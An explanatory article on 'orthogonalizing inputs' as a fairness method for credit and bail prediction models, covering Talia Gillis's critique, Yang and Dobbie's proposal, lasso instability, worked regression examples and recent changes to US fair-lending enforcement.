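# Orthogonalizing inputs for fair prediction: Talia Gillis's critique and her work with Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess

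## Why removing race or sex from an algorithm's inputs may not work

Orthogonalizing inputs is a proposed method for making predictive models fairer. The modeller includes a trait such as race or sex when training the model, then gives everyone the same value of that trait when using it. Other scholars proposed the method, and Talia Gillis, a Columbia Law School professor who works on credit and discrimination law, critiques it in her solo paper *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (2024). Her joint paper with Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021, revised 2023), is about predictions that advise a human decision-maker and does not propose orthogonalization. McLaughlin, who worked on the joint paper at Stanford University, studies how people use algorithmic advice, and Spiess is an econometrician at Stanford's business school.

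Both papers start from doubts about the rule that if a lender may not discriminate by race, its model should not contain race. Much of the case against that rule comes from an earlier law review article, Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* (2022). She argued that regulators and scholars were trying to make algorithms fair by restricting their inputs, and that this no longer works with machine learning.

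### From past loans to a price

A lender that prices loans with a statistical model starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains the model's inputs, x, such as income, debt ratio or the length of the loan, and an outcome, y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The lender trains the model by finding a function f that makes f(x) as close as possible to y across the past loans. To deploy the model, the lender applies f to new applicants. The result is each applicant's predicted probability of default, p, which the lender uses to set an interest rate.

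Fairly small differences in predicted risk matter a lot to the borrower. If a lender needs a 5% expected return on a one-year loan and loses everything in a default, it must charge a rate i that satisfies (1 − p)(1 + i) = 1.05, where p is the predicted risk of default. An applicant with a predicted risk of 2% then pays about 7.1%, and one with a predicted risk of 6% pays about 11.7%.

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids a lender to base certain decisions on. Input exclusion means leaving that trait out of the model in both training and deployment. A proxy is an input that is correlated with a protected characteristic and so carries information about it. Zip code is the standard example, because American neighbourhoods are often racially segregated.

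### What US law forbids

The two most relevant federal statutes are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages and other housing matters, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all kinds of credit. Courts and agencies have traditionally read both as prohibiting two kinds of discrimination.

Disparate treatment means basing a decision directly on a protected characteristic, often with intent to discriminate. A lender can't defend it by showing that the characteristic improves prediction. Disparate impact means applying a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others without good reason. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must first show the disparity and identify the policy that caused it. The lender can then offer a business justification, and the plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory policy would have served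 the same purpose. Predicting default is about the least controversial justification a lender can give. Gillis points out that even disparate-impact cases soon become arguments about inputs, because the parties dispute which variable caused the disparity and whether the lender had good reason to use it.

The ban on disparate treatment still stands in late 2026, but disparate-impact liability has lost much of its federal support. In a rule published on April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation that implements ECOA, said that the act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, notes that the agency had never taken this position in the regulation's nearly 50 years. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact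 claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), so the courts may yet reject them. Mortgage lenders, unlike other lenders, also face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act. The housing department proposed in January to withdraw its own disparate-impact regulation, but this liability rests on court precedent and survives without the regulation, as the law firm Nixon Peabody explained in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). Many state laws also keep disparate-impact liability, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns creditors not to stop testing for disparate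 impact.

Federal regulators of ordinary consumer credit are therefore left mostly with claims of disparate treatment. Lenders can answer such a claim most easily by saying that the model never included the trait, so they now have more reason to rely on excluding it from the inputs.

### Excluding the protected characteristic

In 2019, a man complained that his Apple Card came with a credit line twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis thinks this proves very little, because information about a protected characteristic is spread across everything else a lender records. Suppose a lender leaves out age but predicts default from a borrower's purchase history. If older borrowers default at different rates and also buy different things, the trained model will put weight on purchases that correlate with age. This happens without anyone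 intending it, because age helps to predict default. A ban on using age only makes a difference when age is predictive in this way.

To see how much a lender could infer, Gillis used mortgage applications assembled by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with more than 40 variables for each applicant. She removed one protected characteristic at a time and tried to predict it from the rest. The dataset records age only as above or below the Boston-area median, and the other variables predicted this with high accuracy, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). She ran a similar test for marital status.

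AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible cutoff. If one applicant is drawn at random from above the median age and one from below it, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the older applicant the higher score. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect model yields 1. A model with a hypothetical AUC of 0.8 would rank about 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

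Most of these variables were ones that mortgage lenders have long collected, so Gillis treats the results as a likely lower bound for lenders that also buy data on shopping or phone use. The results show that the variables contain information about age and marital status, but not how much a model trained to predict default would use it. That depends on how much age or marital status adds to the prediction.

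In the same article, Gillis also simulates a lender, but this evidence is weaker because the Boston records do not show who later defaulted. She simulated defaults by modeling which applications lenders had denied and scaling the results to match published default rates. She then trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants and applied it to 2,000 others. Although race was not an input, the predicted risks were lower overall for white applicants than for minority applicants. Gillis warns against treating the default figures as facts about real borrowers. Because the defaults were simulated from denials, they also reflect whatever influenced those denials, including any bias of the loan officers. The simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how large its effect is in the mortgage market.

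Gillis and Spiess had built this kind of simulation together for an essay in 2019. They argued mainly that restricting inputs does little to reduce price gaps and can widen them, and that regulators would do better to test a pricing rule's results before lenders use it. In one comparison, they trained a random forest with race, then without race, and then without race or the ten inputs most correlated with it. Most of the difference between white, Black and Hispanic applicants remained when they removed race. It shrank but did not disappear when they also removed the ten other inputs. Removing race alone could hardly have changed much, because race had no direct effect on default in their simulated data. The result for the ten correlated inputs is more interesting, because many people would try removing proxies next.

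### Excluding proxies, or allowing only approved inputs

To remove proxies, someone has to decide which inputs count as proxies. Almost every input that predicts default, including income, is correlated with race to some degree, and there is no agreed point at which the correlation becomes too strong. The housing department tried to write a test for proxies in 2019. Its draft rule would have let a lender defend a model by showing that it did not rely on close substitutes for protected characteristics. The department dropped the provisions on algorithms from the final rule a year later.

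Banning well-known proxies for race can also leave better predictors of race in place. In the Boston data, Gillis could predict race better from the standard credit variables than from zip codes, so a regulator who banned only zip codes would have removed the weaker source of information about race. When many inputs are each weakly related to race, inspecting them one by one will not reveal how well they predict it together.

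A stricter option is to let models use only inputs that a regulator has approved in advance. This gives more control, but the obvious candidates, such as income and credit scores, can be proxies themselves. Gillis's larger objection is that an approved list could shut out people with little credit history, a harm that can be easy to miss when a rule covers only inputs. About 11% of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had records too thin or too old to score. Around 15% of Black and Latino consumers had no record, compared with 9% of white consumers. Rent and utility payments could show that some people without scores are good risks, but a short list would probably exclude such data. She cites a CFPB finding that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average annual rates 16% lower. That finding covers a single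 lender, and she acknowledges that new data can also widen gaps.

### When including race narrows the gap

Gillis also argues that exclusion can make things worse. In her example, a lender wants to know an applicant's ability, because ability affects future income, but can observe only whether the applicant went to college. Suppose minority applicants are less likely to have gone to college at any given level of ability, perhaps because their families had less money. Attendance then measures their ability less well, and not having gone to college is weaker evidence of low ability for them than for white applicants.

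An invented example with 100 white and 100 minority applicants illustrates the mechanism. Half of each group has high ability. High-ability applicants default 4% of the time and the others 12%, regardless of race. Among white applicants, 80% of those with high ability and 20% of the others went to college. Among minority applicants, the shares are 40% and 10%.

| | White applicants | Minority applicants |
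|---|---|---|
| Went to college | 50 | 25 |
| High-ability people among those who did not | 10 of 50 | 30 of 75 |
| Predicted default without race: college / no college | 5.6% / 9.4% | 5.6% / 9.4% |
| Average prediction without race | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Predicted default with race: college / no college | 5.6% / 10.4% | 5.6% / 8.8% |
| Average prediction with race | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The true average risk is 8% in both groups. A model without race has to give everyone who skipped college the same prediction, 9.4%, which is too high for the minority applicants and too low for the white ones. Since more minority applicants skipped college, their average prediction is about one percentage point higher than that of white applicants. A model with race can give applicants who skipped college a different prediction for each group. This closes the gap completely only because the example gives both groups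 the same spread of ability. In general, a model that excludes race has to use an input the same way for everyone, even if its meaning differs between groups.

Including race could also widen disparities. If employers discriminate against minority workers, a minority applicant may face a higher risk of losing income than a white applicant with the same recorded inputs. A model that included race would then predict more defaults for minority applicants, and the average gap would grow. Gillis accepts this. She argues that nobody can tell from a list of inputs whether including race will widen or narrow disparities, so regulators have to test the outcomes.

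### What an audit of a real lender found

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, December 2025) examines 79,251 three-year personal loans from a large US online platform that prices loans automatically and leaves race and gender out of its model. The loans date from 2019, and the data include all the variables the platform used to assess risk.

Their test compared the returns on loans to different groups, which should be roughly the same if a lender prices risk accurately. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that cannot explain the lower returns on loans to Black and male borrowers. These borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so their loans should have earned slightly more.

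Coots and colleagues traced the differences in part to errors in predicted risk. A model without race and gender underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs. They also had to use estimates of race and gender based on borrowers' names and, for race, where they lived. But they had data on real repayments, which the Boston simulation lacked.

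The audit supports the claim that the effect of excluding protected characteristics has no predictable direction. At the same lender, leaving them out made loans too cheap for Black borrowers, given their repayment record, and too expensive for women. Adding race would raise Black borrowers' predicted risk, which was already high, and so would probably widen the average gap, the reverse of the college example. Adding gender would lower the price for women. Coots and colleagues found that including both characteristics would correct the errors, but that a lender who did so would break fair lending law.

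## What orthogonalizing inputs means and what it costs in accuracy

Orthogonalization is a compromise between leaving race out of a model and using it to price loans. The lender uses data on past borrowers' race to keep race from distorting the weights on the other inputs, but doesn't need to know the race of new applicants.

### Deriving the method

The simplest case has one ordinary input, X, and one protected characteristic, G, which is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that the outcome follows

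Y = a + bX + cG + e

where a is a constant and e is random error unrelated to X and G. The slope b is how much Y rises with one more unit of X among people of the same group. The coefficient c is the difference in Y between members and non-members with the same X. Neither has to be a causal effect.

If the lender leaves out G and regresses Y on X alone, it gets the slope Cov(X,Y)/Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y turns this into

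b + c · Cov(X,G)/Var(X)

because a and e have no covariance with X. Economists call the extra term omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if G adds nothing to the prediction (c = 0) or if X and G are uncorrelated. Otherwise X partly stands in for G. Johndrow (2016), in *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, gives this as the reason why dropping a protected variable from a linear model is not enough. It also suggests a test for proxies, which *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes: train the model with and without the protected characteristic, and see whether it relies less on a suspect input once the characteristic is available.

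Orthogonalization gets rid of the extra term by regressing Y on both X and G. In deployment the lender keeps a, b and c but replaces each person's G with the average, Ḡ:

prediction = a + bX + cḠ

The last term is now the same for everyone, so it affects the level of the predictions but not their order. Using the average keeps the mean prediction equal to the mean outcome, which matters to a lender that uses the predictions to set prices.

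The name "orthogonalizing inputs" can mislead because "orthogonal" means uncorrelated in statistics, but the method does not change X itself. If X is higher in one group, the predictions will also differ between the groups.

### Residualizing

Residualizing does change X. The modeller subtracts from each input the part that group membership predicts, which with two groups is the average for the person's own group. He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019), in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, do this for many inputs and several protected characteristics at once. They call it "orthogonalization" in their title, which shows how easily the two methods get confused.

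Orthogonalizing and residualizing are also easy to confuse because both use the same slopes, b. He and colleagues point out that a linear regression on residualized inputs has the same slopes as a regression on the original inputs with G included. But orthogonalizing multiplies b by X, while residualizing multiplies it by X minus the group's average. A lender that residualizes must therefore know every new applicant's group to know which average to subtract.

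In return, the predictions of a linear regression are uncorrelated with group membership. He and colleagues don't guarantee this for more flexible models such as random forests, which can pick up differences between groups that don't show up as correlations. They also include a setting that residualizes the inputs only partly, because fully residualizing them makes predictions worse.

### Four rules compared

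Suppose, for example, that a = 0, b = 2 and c = 3, and that half the population belongs to group 1. X averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, with a variance of 1 within each group. The average outcome is then 0 in group 0 and 5 in group 1.

When the groups are the same size, Var(G) is 0.25. Cov(X,G) is also 0.25, because the average of X rises by one unit when G does. Var(X) is 1.25, of which 1 comes from differences within groups and 0.25 from the difference between them. When the regression omits G, the slope on X is therefore 2 + 3 × 0.25/1.25 = 2.6.

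| Rule | Prediction | Average gap | Conditional disparity | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware | 2X + 3G | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Input exclusion | 1.2 + 2.6X | 2.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Orthogonalization | 1.5 + 2X | 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Residualizing | 2.5 + 2(X − G) | 0 | −2 | 6.25 |

The average gap is group 1's average prediction minus group 0's. The conditional disparity is the difference between two people with the same X, one from each group. The last column measures lost accuracy, as the increase in expected squared error over the group-aware rule. That rule makes the best possible use of X and G, so the increase equals the average squared distance between its predictions and those of the other rule:

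- Orthogonalization predicts 1.5 too little for everyone in group 1 and 1.5 too much for everyone in group 0, and 1.5² = 2.25.
- Residualizing is off by 2.5 in the same directions, and 2.5² = 6.25.
- Input exclusion is off by 1.2 on average in each group, which contributes 1.44. Its inflated slope adds another 0.6² × 1 = 0.36 within the groups, for a total of 1.8.

For two people with X = 1, one from each group, the group-aware rule predicts 2 for the person in group 0 and 5 for the person in group 1. This is accurate, but it penalizes people directly for their group. Input exclusion predicts 3.8 for both, and orthogonalization predicts 3.5. Exclusion puts too much weight on X because high values of X are more common in group 1. Orthogonalization removes the excess and keeps the part of the gap between the groups' average predictions that comes from actual differences in X. Residualizing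 predicts 4.5 for the person in group 0 and 2.5 for the person in group 1. It closes the average gap by treating people with the same X differently, this time in group 1's favour. No other rule that closes the gap has a lower squared error.

Orthogonalization can never be more accurate than exclusion here, because exclusion already fits the best straight line through X. In general, orthogonalization adds c²·Var(G) to the squared error, while exclusion adds only a fraction 1 − ρ² of that, where ρ is the correlation between X and G (ρ² is 0.2 in the example). So the better X works as a proxy for G, the more accuracy a lender gives up by switching from exclusion to orthogonalization. Orthogonalization still adds much less error than a rule that bans X as well as G, which would have to predict 2.5 for everyone and would add 10.25.

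Orthogonalization also does not always narrow the average gap. If c were −3 instead of 3, members of group 1 would have outcomes 1 lower on average than everyone else, but exclusion would still predict outcomes 1.4 higher for them, and orthogonalization 2 higher. Orthogonalization widens the gap here because it removes X's role as a proxy, which was offsetting part of the error. A lender would have to know the signs of c and of the correlation to tell whether orthogonalization would narrow the gap or widen it.

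### Where the proposal came from

The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed the method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. They illustrated it with data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, an American program that predicts which unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits. They claimed that the method eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than banning contentious inputs such as zip codes. In the example, this claim concerns the comparison with 10.25, not the one with 1.8.

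The computer science paper *Eliminating Latent Discrimination: Train Then Mask* (2018) also traces latent discrimination to omitted-variable bias. It notes that simply adding group membership to the model would replace latent discrimination with explicit discrimination.

Crystal Yang, a law professor at Harvard, and Will Dobbie, an economist there, make the most developed legal case in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020). They surveyed eight algorithms that police, courts and parole boards use and found that all excluded race and none excluded criminal history. Only some excluded education or employment, with no clear principle behind the choice. Excluding everything correlated with race would be consistent, but it would probably leave nothing to predict with.

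Pope and Sydnor sorted inputs into socially acceptable, unacceptable and contentious. Yang and Dobbie reject that sorting because people disagree about what is acceptable. They treat all proxy effects as unwarranted and offer two ways to remove them.

One is orthogonalization, under the name "colorblinding inputs". The other, "minorities as whites", trains the model on white people only and applies it to everyone. If the inputs have the same slopes in both groups, the two methods rank people identically, but the predicted values can still differ a lot. If group 0 in the example were the white group, a model trained only on its members would predict 2X for everyone, which is 3 too low for each person in group 1. That error may not matter to a judge who releases the lowest-risk half of defendants, but it would lead a lender to misprice its loans.

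Yang and Dobbie prefer white people as the baseline because biased policing may have distorted the arrest records of Black people. This baseline keeps any such distortion out of the weights, but a Black defendant with an arrest that a white person would have avoided still gets a higher score for it. Yang and Dobbie concede that neither method corrects errors in the inputs or in the recorded outcomes.

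### The New York test

Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on 264,379 criminal cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. The defendants were Black and white men whom judges had released before trial, and the outcome was whether they missed a court date. About 10% of white defendants and 16% of Black defendants missed one. The model had 11 inputs, including age, current charges, past convictions and past failures to appear, roughly in the style of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool.

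All the inputs were correlated with race. In the regression that included race, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same inputs. Taking race out changed the other weights, mostly by very little. A drunk-driving charge, more common among white defendants, lowered predicted risk by 6.4 points when the model included race and 7.2 when it did not. Ten more years of age lowered it by 2.6 points with race included and 2.8 without. The weight on past failures to appear hardly changed.

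They then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Black men made up 76% of the sample.

| Rule | Black share of those released, 50% release | Missed court, 50% release | Black share of those released, 90% release | Missed court, 90% release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware | 63.6% | 8.35% | 73.8% | 12.58% |
| Race excluded | 69.5% | 8.38% | 74.3% | 12.61% |
| Orthogonalization | 70.4% | 8.40% | 74.3% | 12.60% |
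| Trained on white men only | 70.3% | 8.42% | 74.5% | 12.90% |

The results go in the direction that Yang and Dobbie expected, but nearly all of the change comes from excluding race. At a 50% release rate, exclusion raises the Black share by about six points and orthogonalization adds less than one. At a 90% release rate, orthogonalization adds almost nothing. The loss in accuracy is also tiny. It equals c²·Var(G), which with c = 0.035 adds about 0.0002 to a squared error of roughly 0.12. Even with race included, the model explained less than 5% of the variation in who missed court. Results could be quite different in a setting with a larger c or with inputs that are more predictive of race.

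Yang and Dobbie estimate that at a 50% release rate, orthogonalization would have freed 3,500 more Black defendants citywide than exclusion and led to 76 more missed appearances. Both numbers look about twice as high as they should be. They match the percentage changes multiplied by all 379,048 cases that continued past arraignment, but the percentages apply only to the half of defendants who are released. Multiplying by that half instead would give about 1,700 more Black defendants freed and 40 more missed appearances.

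The regression on white men also raises a problem for orthogonalization. A property charge raised the predicted risk by 2.6 points among white men but lowered it by 1.3 points in the full sample. The inputs evidently relate to risk differently for white men than for everyone else, so a single slope averages the two relationships and may fit neither group well.

### Whether a model may train on race

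Yang and Dobbie base their legal argument on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which they read as forbidding different treatment of individuals because of their race. Lawyers call this the anticlassification principle. In deployment, the method assigns every defendant the same value for race, so two defendants with the same record get the same score. Race affects the scores only through training, by setting the weights on the other inputs, and those weights apply to everyone. Yang and Dobbie conclude that nobody gets a different score because of their own race. In their view, excluding race does worse by this standard, because it lets race back in through proxies.

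An obvious objection is that someone still has to classify past defendants by race, which changes who gets released. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in the *Iowa Law Review*, list such models among possible remedies for proxy discrimination, but they also write, as quoted by Yang and Dobbie, that "the process explicitly discriminates with respect to membership in a legally protected group". The objection seems stronger against training only on white people, because the modeller then discards everyone else's records.

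Yang and Dobbie reply that not every use of race counts as a racial classification under the Constitution. Courts have upheld questions about race in the census and police use of racial descriptions of suspects. In redistricting, awareness of race does not by itself trigger strict scrutiny, the demanding test that courts apply to racial classifications. The model also never learns from race alone. Other defenders of the approach, such as Harned and Wallach, compare training on race to the bias audits that employers and universities already carry out.

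They also cite, less convincingly, the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, who argues that treating people as individuals may require attention to race, because race can affect what someone's record is evidence of. But under orthogonalization, the same record counts in the same way for everyone. Eidelson's argument, if correct, favours a group-aware model, which Yang and Dobbie think would be legally risky.

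The fact about deployment is correct, so the argument depends on whether a rule's legality turns only on how it treats individuals or also on why someone chose it. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) suggests that the reason can matter. New Haven threw out a firefighter promotion exam for every candidate because no Black candidate would have been immediately eligible for promotion, and the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment. Yang and Dobbie discuss the case only as an obstacle to setting different cutoffs for different groups. They could answer that New Haven acted after seeing the candidates' results, whereas a modeller sets the weights in advance and without a racial target. This distinction is reasonable, but a court might not accept it.

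In 2023 the Supreme Court also ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The admissions programs took applicants' own race into account, which orthogonalization does not do. Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, quotes Yang and Dobbie in support of color-blind alternatives after the ruling, but Yang and Dobbie wrote their article before it, so the article can't show how courts will apply the ruling.

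The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private lenders. A lender would need courts to read the fair lending statutes' ban on disparate treatment the same way. It also has less reason to take the risk now that federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact.

The legal argument does not apply to residualizing, although Yang and Dobbie write as if it did. Gillis objected in an early draft that orthogonalization is unstable with the lasso, a machine-learning method that drops many inputs from a regression. Yang and Dobbie answered that a modeller could first residualize each input with respect to race and then train on the result, and that this mirrors the original procedure. But a court would then have to look up each new defendant's race to compute a score, and two defendants with identical records but different races would get different scores. Training only on white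 people avoids this problem, because computing a score then requires nobody's race.

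## Gillis's test of the method on loan data

Yang and Dobbie tested orthogonalization with an ordinary regression on 11 inputs. Lenders that use machine learning often have many more inputs and rely on an algorithm to choose among them. In *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, Gillis (2024) examined how well the method works under those conditions. She presented the paper at the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law in Boston in March 2024.

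Gillis used the lasso to predict loan defaults from US mortgage records and from German credit data. The lasso did not select race or sex consistently, and the weights on them varied from model to model. When she gave everyone the same value of race or sex, the models differed meaningfully in their predictions and in the resulting disparities. The mortgage defaults were presumably simulated, as in her earlier work, because the records come from Home Mortgage Disclosure Act reports, which do not cover repayment.

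An unsigned abstract from October 2021, *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions*, makes the same argument on practical and conceptual grounds. In practice, even a little noise in the data changes which inputs the lasso selects. Conceptually, a predictive algorithm often isn't meant to estimate an underlying model, so a lender can't treat the algorithm's weight on race as a measure of how race relates to default.

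### How the lasso selects inputs

An ordinary regression chooses the slopes that minimize the squared error on past cases. With many inputs it starts to fit noise, and the lasso counters this with a penalty on the size of the slopes. For one ordinary input X and a group variable G, it minimizes

½ · average of (Y − b·X − c·G)² + λ(|b| + |c|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An input gets a slope other than zero only if its covariance with whatever the other inputs leave unexplained is larger than λ. If X and G carry much the same information, whichever one enters the model leaves little for the other to explain.

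Suppose X, G and Y all have mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between X and G is 0.9, and λ is 0.1. The two groups are the same size, so G is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. In one sample of past borrowers, the covariance with Y is 0.30 for X and 0.27 for G. The lasso gives X a slope of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. G's covariance with the unexplained part of Y is then 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.09, which is less than λ, so the lasso drops G. If the two covariances were swapped, the lasso would keep G and drop X.

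| Covariance with Y in the sample | Trained model | Average gap in training | Model in deployment | Average gap in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X 0.30, G 0.27 | 0.20X | 0.36 | 0.20X | 0.36 |
| X 0.29, G 0.29 | 0.10X + 0.10G | 0.38 | 0.10X | 0.18 |
| X 0.27, G 0.30 | 0.20G | 0.40 | 0 for everyone | 0 |

The three models have similar average gaps in training, but giving everyone the same G affects them very differently. Where the lasso dropped G, fixing G's value changes nothing, and the lender gets the same model as if it had excluded G from the start. Where the lasso dropped X, the model then predicts the same risk for everyone.

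Chance alone can produce differences this small. If the true covariances were both 0.29, the lasso would drop G in roughly a quarter of samples of 200 borrowers, and X about as often. With 2,000 borrowers and the same penalty, it would drop each only about 3% of the time. But a real lender may have dozens of overlapping inputs, and so many more pairs with nearly equal covariances, where chance can determine which input the lasso drops.

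Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, show this instability on a larger scale. They drew ten samples from the same simulated population of mortgage applicants and ran a lasso on each, with more than 80 variables to choose from. A few variables appeared in every model, but the others changed a lot from sample to sample. The predicted risks for each racial group were still similar across the three models they plotted. They concluded that a list of the variables in a model reveals little about how it treats people.

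They did not single out the race variable, so this is only indirect evidence about orthogonalization. Still, the similar predictions should not reassure a lender that wants to orthogonalize. Models can make similar predictions when they use each person's race but different ones once everyone is assigned the same value, as in the table.

### What the weight on race measures

Even if the lasso selected race every time, Gillis would still object to the method. She argues that orthogonalization assumes the model has accurately estimated how the protected characteristic relates to the outcome, so that the lender can isolate and neutralize that relationship. But a lasso is built for accurate prediction. When two inputs carry the same information, which one gets the weight hardly affects the lasso's accuracy, though it matters a great deal for orthogonalization. *Machine Labor* (Angrist and Frandsen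 2019) makes a similar point about economics, where researchers mostly ask causal questions and machine learning mostly makes predictions.

A lender can orthogonalize without knowing the causal effect of race, so the objection would go too far if it meant otherwise. But orthogonalization does need the right slopes on the other inputs, and the lasso gets those wrong too. In the middle row of the table, an ordinary regression would give X and G slopes of about 0.15 each, and orthogonalization would leave a gap of 0.27 instead of 0.18. The penalty causes this error, not chance, so more data would help only if the lender also reduced the penalty.

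### Exempting race from the penalty

An obvious fix is to penalize every slope except the one on race. This always keeps race in the model, which solves the problem of unstable selection, at least for race. The other inputs get the same slopes as in a lasso on residualized inputs, which was Yang and Dobbie's answer to Gillis's early draft. The lender can apply these slopes to an applicant's original inputs without knowing the applicant's race.

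This does not answer the conceptual objection. If G were exempt from the penalty, the lasso would drop X in all three samples in the table, because G already explains most of what X could. The deployed model would then predict the same risk for everyone. A weaker penalty would keep X, but its slope would be too small.

Refitting can correct the slopes. *High-Dimensional Metrics in R*, a software guide, describes a version of the lasso that selects inputs and then runs an ordinary regression on them, which removes some of the bias caused by the penalty. This would help only if the lender kept race in the model. In the first sample, where G dropped out, refitting would raise the slope on X from 0.20 to 0.30 and the average gap from 0.36 to 0.54.

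A lender with few inputs and many past borrowers could also do without the lasso. Yang and Dobbie were in that position, so neither of Gillis's objections has much force against their regression. Her critique applies mainly to lenders with many overlapping inputs.

### Averaging over groups in other models

In more flexible models, the effect of race can depend on the other inputs, so the modeller can't replace it with an average. Instead, the modeller computes each person's prediction once for every racial group and averages the results, using the same weights for everyone.

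In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), Tenev, who worked at a federal bank regulator, tested this on 2,067,993 US mortgage applications from 2018. Tenev took the lenders' real decisions and randomly switched some approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials, roughly doubling their denial rate. Tenev then trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the altered decisions to measure how much of the added bias each version of the model would reproduce.

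| | Denial rate, Hispanic or Latino | Denial rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| Real decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model that excludes ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Model that averages over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% |

Excluding ethnicity removed little of the bias, while averaging removed more than half. Some of the remaining bias came from the cutoff. Tenev had the models deny about 7.2% of all applicants, the same rate as in the biased data, but real lenders had denied 6.5%. Averaging did not reduce accuracy in predicting the real decisions, with an AUC of 0.785 compared with 0.784 for exclusion.

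This is better evidence for the method than the New York bail data, where orthogonalization barely differed from exclusion. But it is also a favourable case, because Tenev added the bias to the data and made it depend directly on ethnicity. In a second test, Tenev switched approvals to denials in heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods. Averaging worked well in that test when it covered county as well as ethnicity, so a modeller would have to guess which variables had carried the bias. Tenev also modelled approvals rather than defaults and did not report how much the results would vary between samples, so the study does not test Gillis's instability objection.

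Tenev points out that everyone's average was close to the prediction for a non-Hispanic applicant, because Hispanic and Latino applicants made up 7.2% of the sample. This is another weakness of averaging, since it can be unfair to a minority applicant if an input means something different in the two groups. Among applicants with debt payments above 80% of income, for instance, lenders denied 75% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80% of others.

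A study of university admissions gives more support to the conceptual objection. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) converted 1,112 applications to a public policy master's program into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. They trained a model on these embeddings to predict the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20. They also made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The model scored the male versions 0.67 points lower on average.

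This difference almost disappeared when Isley and colleagues gave the model richer information about applicants. They therefore think the officers were not biased against men, and that gender was a proxy for qualifications the embeddings had missed. Averaging the male and female scores also removed the difference, but it disadvantaged women. The resulting model selected fewer women and a weaker class than one based on 396 measures the researchers had developed with admissions staff. That comparison favours the researchers' own method and comes from a single program. But it shows how a model's weight on a protected characteristic can reflect information missing from the other inputs, which averaging then discards.

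### Correcting the inputs directly

Other researchers avoid the weight on race and correct the inputs or the predictions directly. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, did this with New York bail cases. They wanted to give the same average risk score to Black and white defendants who would behave the same way after release. An ordinary model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

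They first estimated how much each input, such as a past felony conviction, differed by race among defendants with the same misconduct potential. They then subtracted that difference and trained a linear model on the corrected inputs. Ordinary residualizing also removes differences that reflect actual differences in misconduct.

Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. New York assigns bail judges more or less at random, and some release 85% of defendants or more, so Arnold and colleagues used the results of lenient judges to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone. The corrected model removed the 2.5-point difference and had a 12.1% lower squared error than the ordinary model. The improvement in accuracy came from accounting for the detained defendants, which on its own reduced the error by about 12.5%, while correcting the inputs made the model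 slightly less accurate.

This method meets both of Gillis's objections, at least for linear models. The 12 inputs were fixed in advance, so there is no unstable selection, and the method does not need the weight on race in a model of misconduct. Its legal position is weaker because, like residualizing, it requires each new defendant's race, which Arnold and colleagues acknowledge could count as disparate treatment. They also tried choosing weights that make the racial differences in the inputs cancel out, which was about as accurate. That version needs no one's race in deployment, provided race is not itself an input.

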